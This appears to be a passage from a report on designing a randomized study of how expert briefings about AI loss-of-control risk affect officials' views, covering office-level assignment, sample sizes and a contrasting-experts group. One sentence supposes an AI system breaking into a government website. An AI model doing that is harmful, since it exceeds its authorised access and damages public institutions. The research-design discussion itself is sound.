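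The researchers should assign whole offices to a group instead of individuals, because an adviser who attends a briefing might explain it to a colleague in the waiting group. This requires somewhat more participants, since people in the same office tend to give similar answers. With two participants from each office and a correlation of 0.2 between their answers, the number needed rises from 131 to about 157.

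The researchers could recruit about 131 more people for a group that hears an equally careful case from experts who think a loss of control is unlikely. If briefings teach the argument, comprehension should rise in both groups while their views diverge. If people simply agree with whoever spoke to them last, the signatures that campaigners collect mean much less than they seem to.

Random assignment also keeps the effect of news events from being mistaken for the effect of the briefing, a problem that would affect any repeat of IST's survey. If another AI system broke into a government website halfway through the study, both groups would hear the news, so the difference between them would still show the effect of the briefing. With a single group surveyed before and after, researchers could not tell whether the briefing or the news had changed the answers.

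Campaigners could give the briefings, but someone else should run the surveys and publish the questions and scoring rules in advance. The study would still cover only officials who agree to take part, and those who decline may well understand the least. Public records offer a partial check, because even legislators who never answer a survey leave a record of votes and speeches, though civil servants and advisers leave much less.
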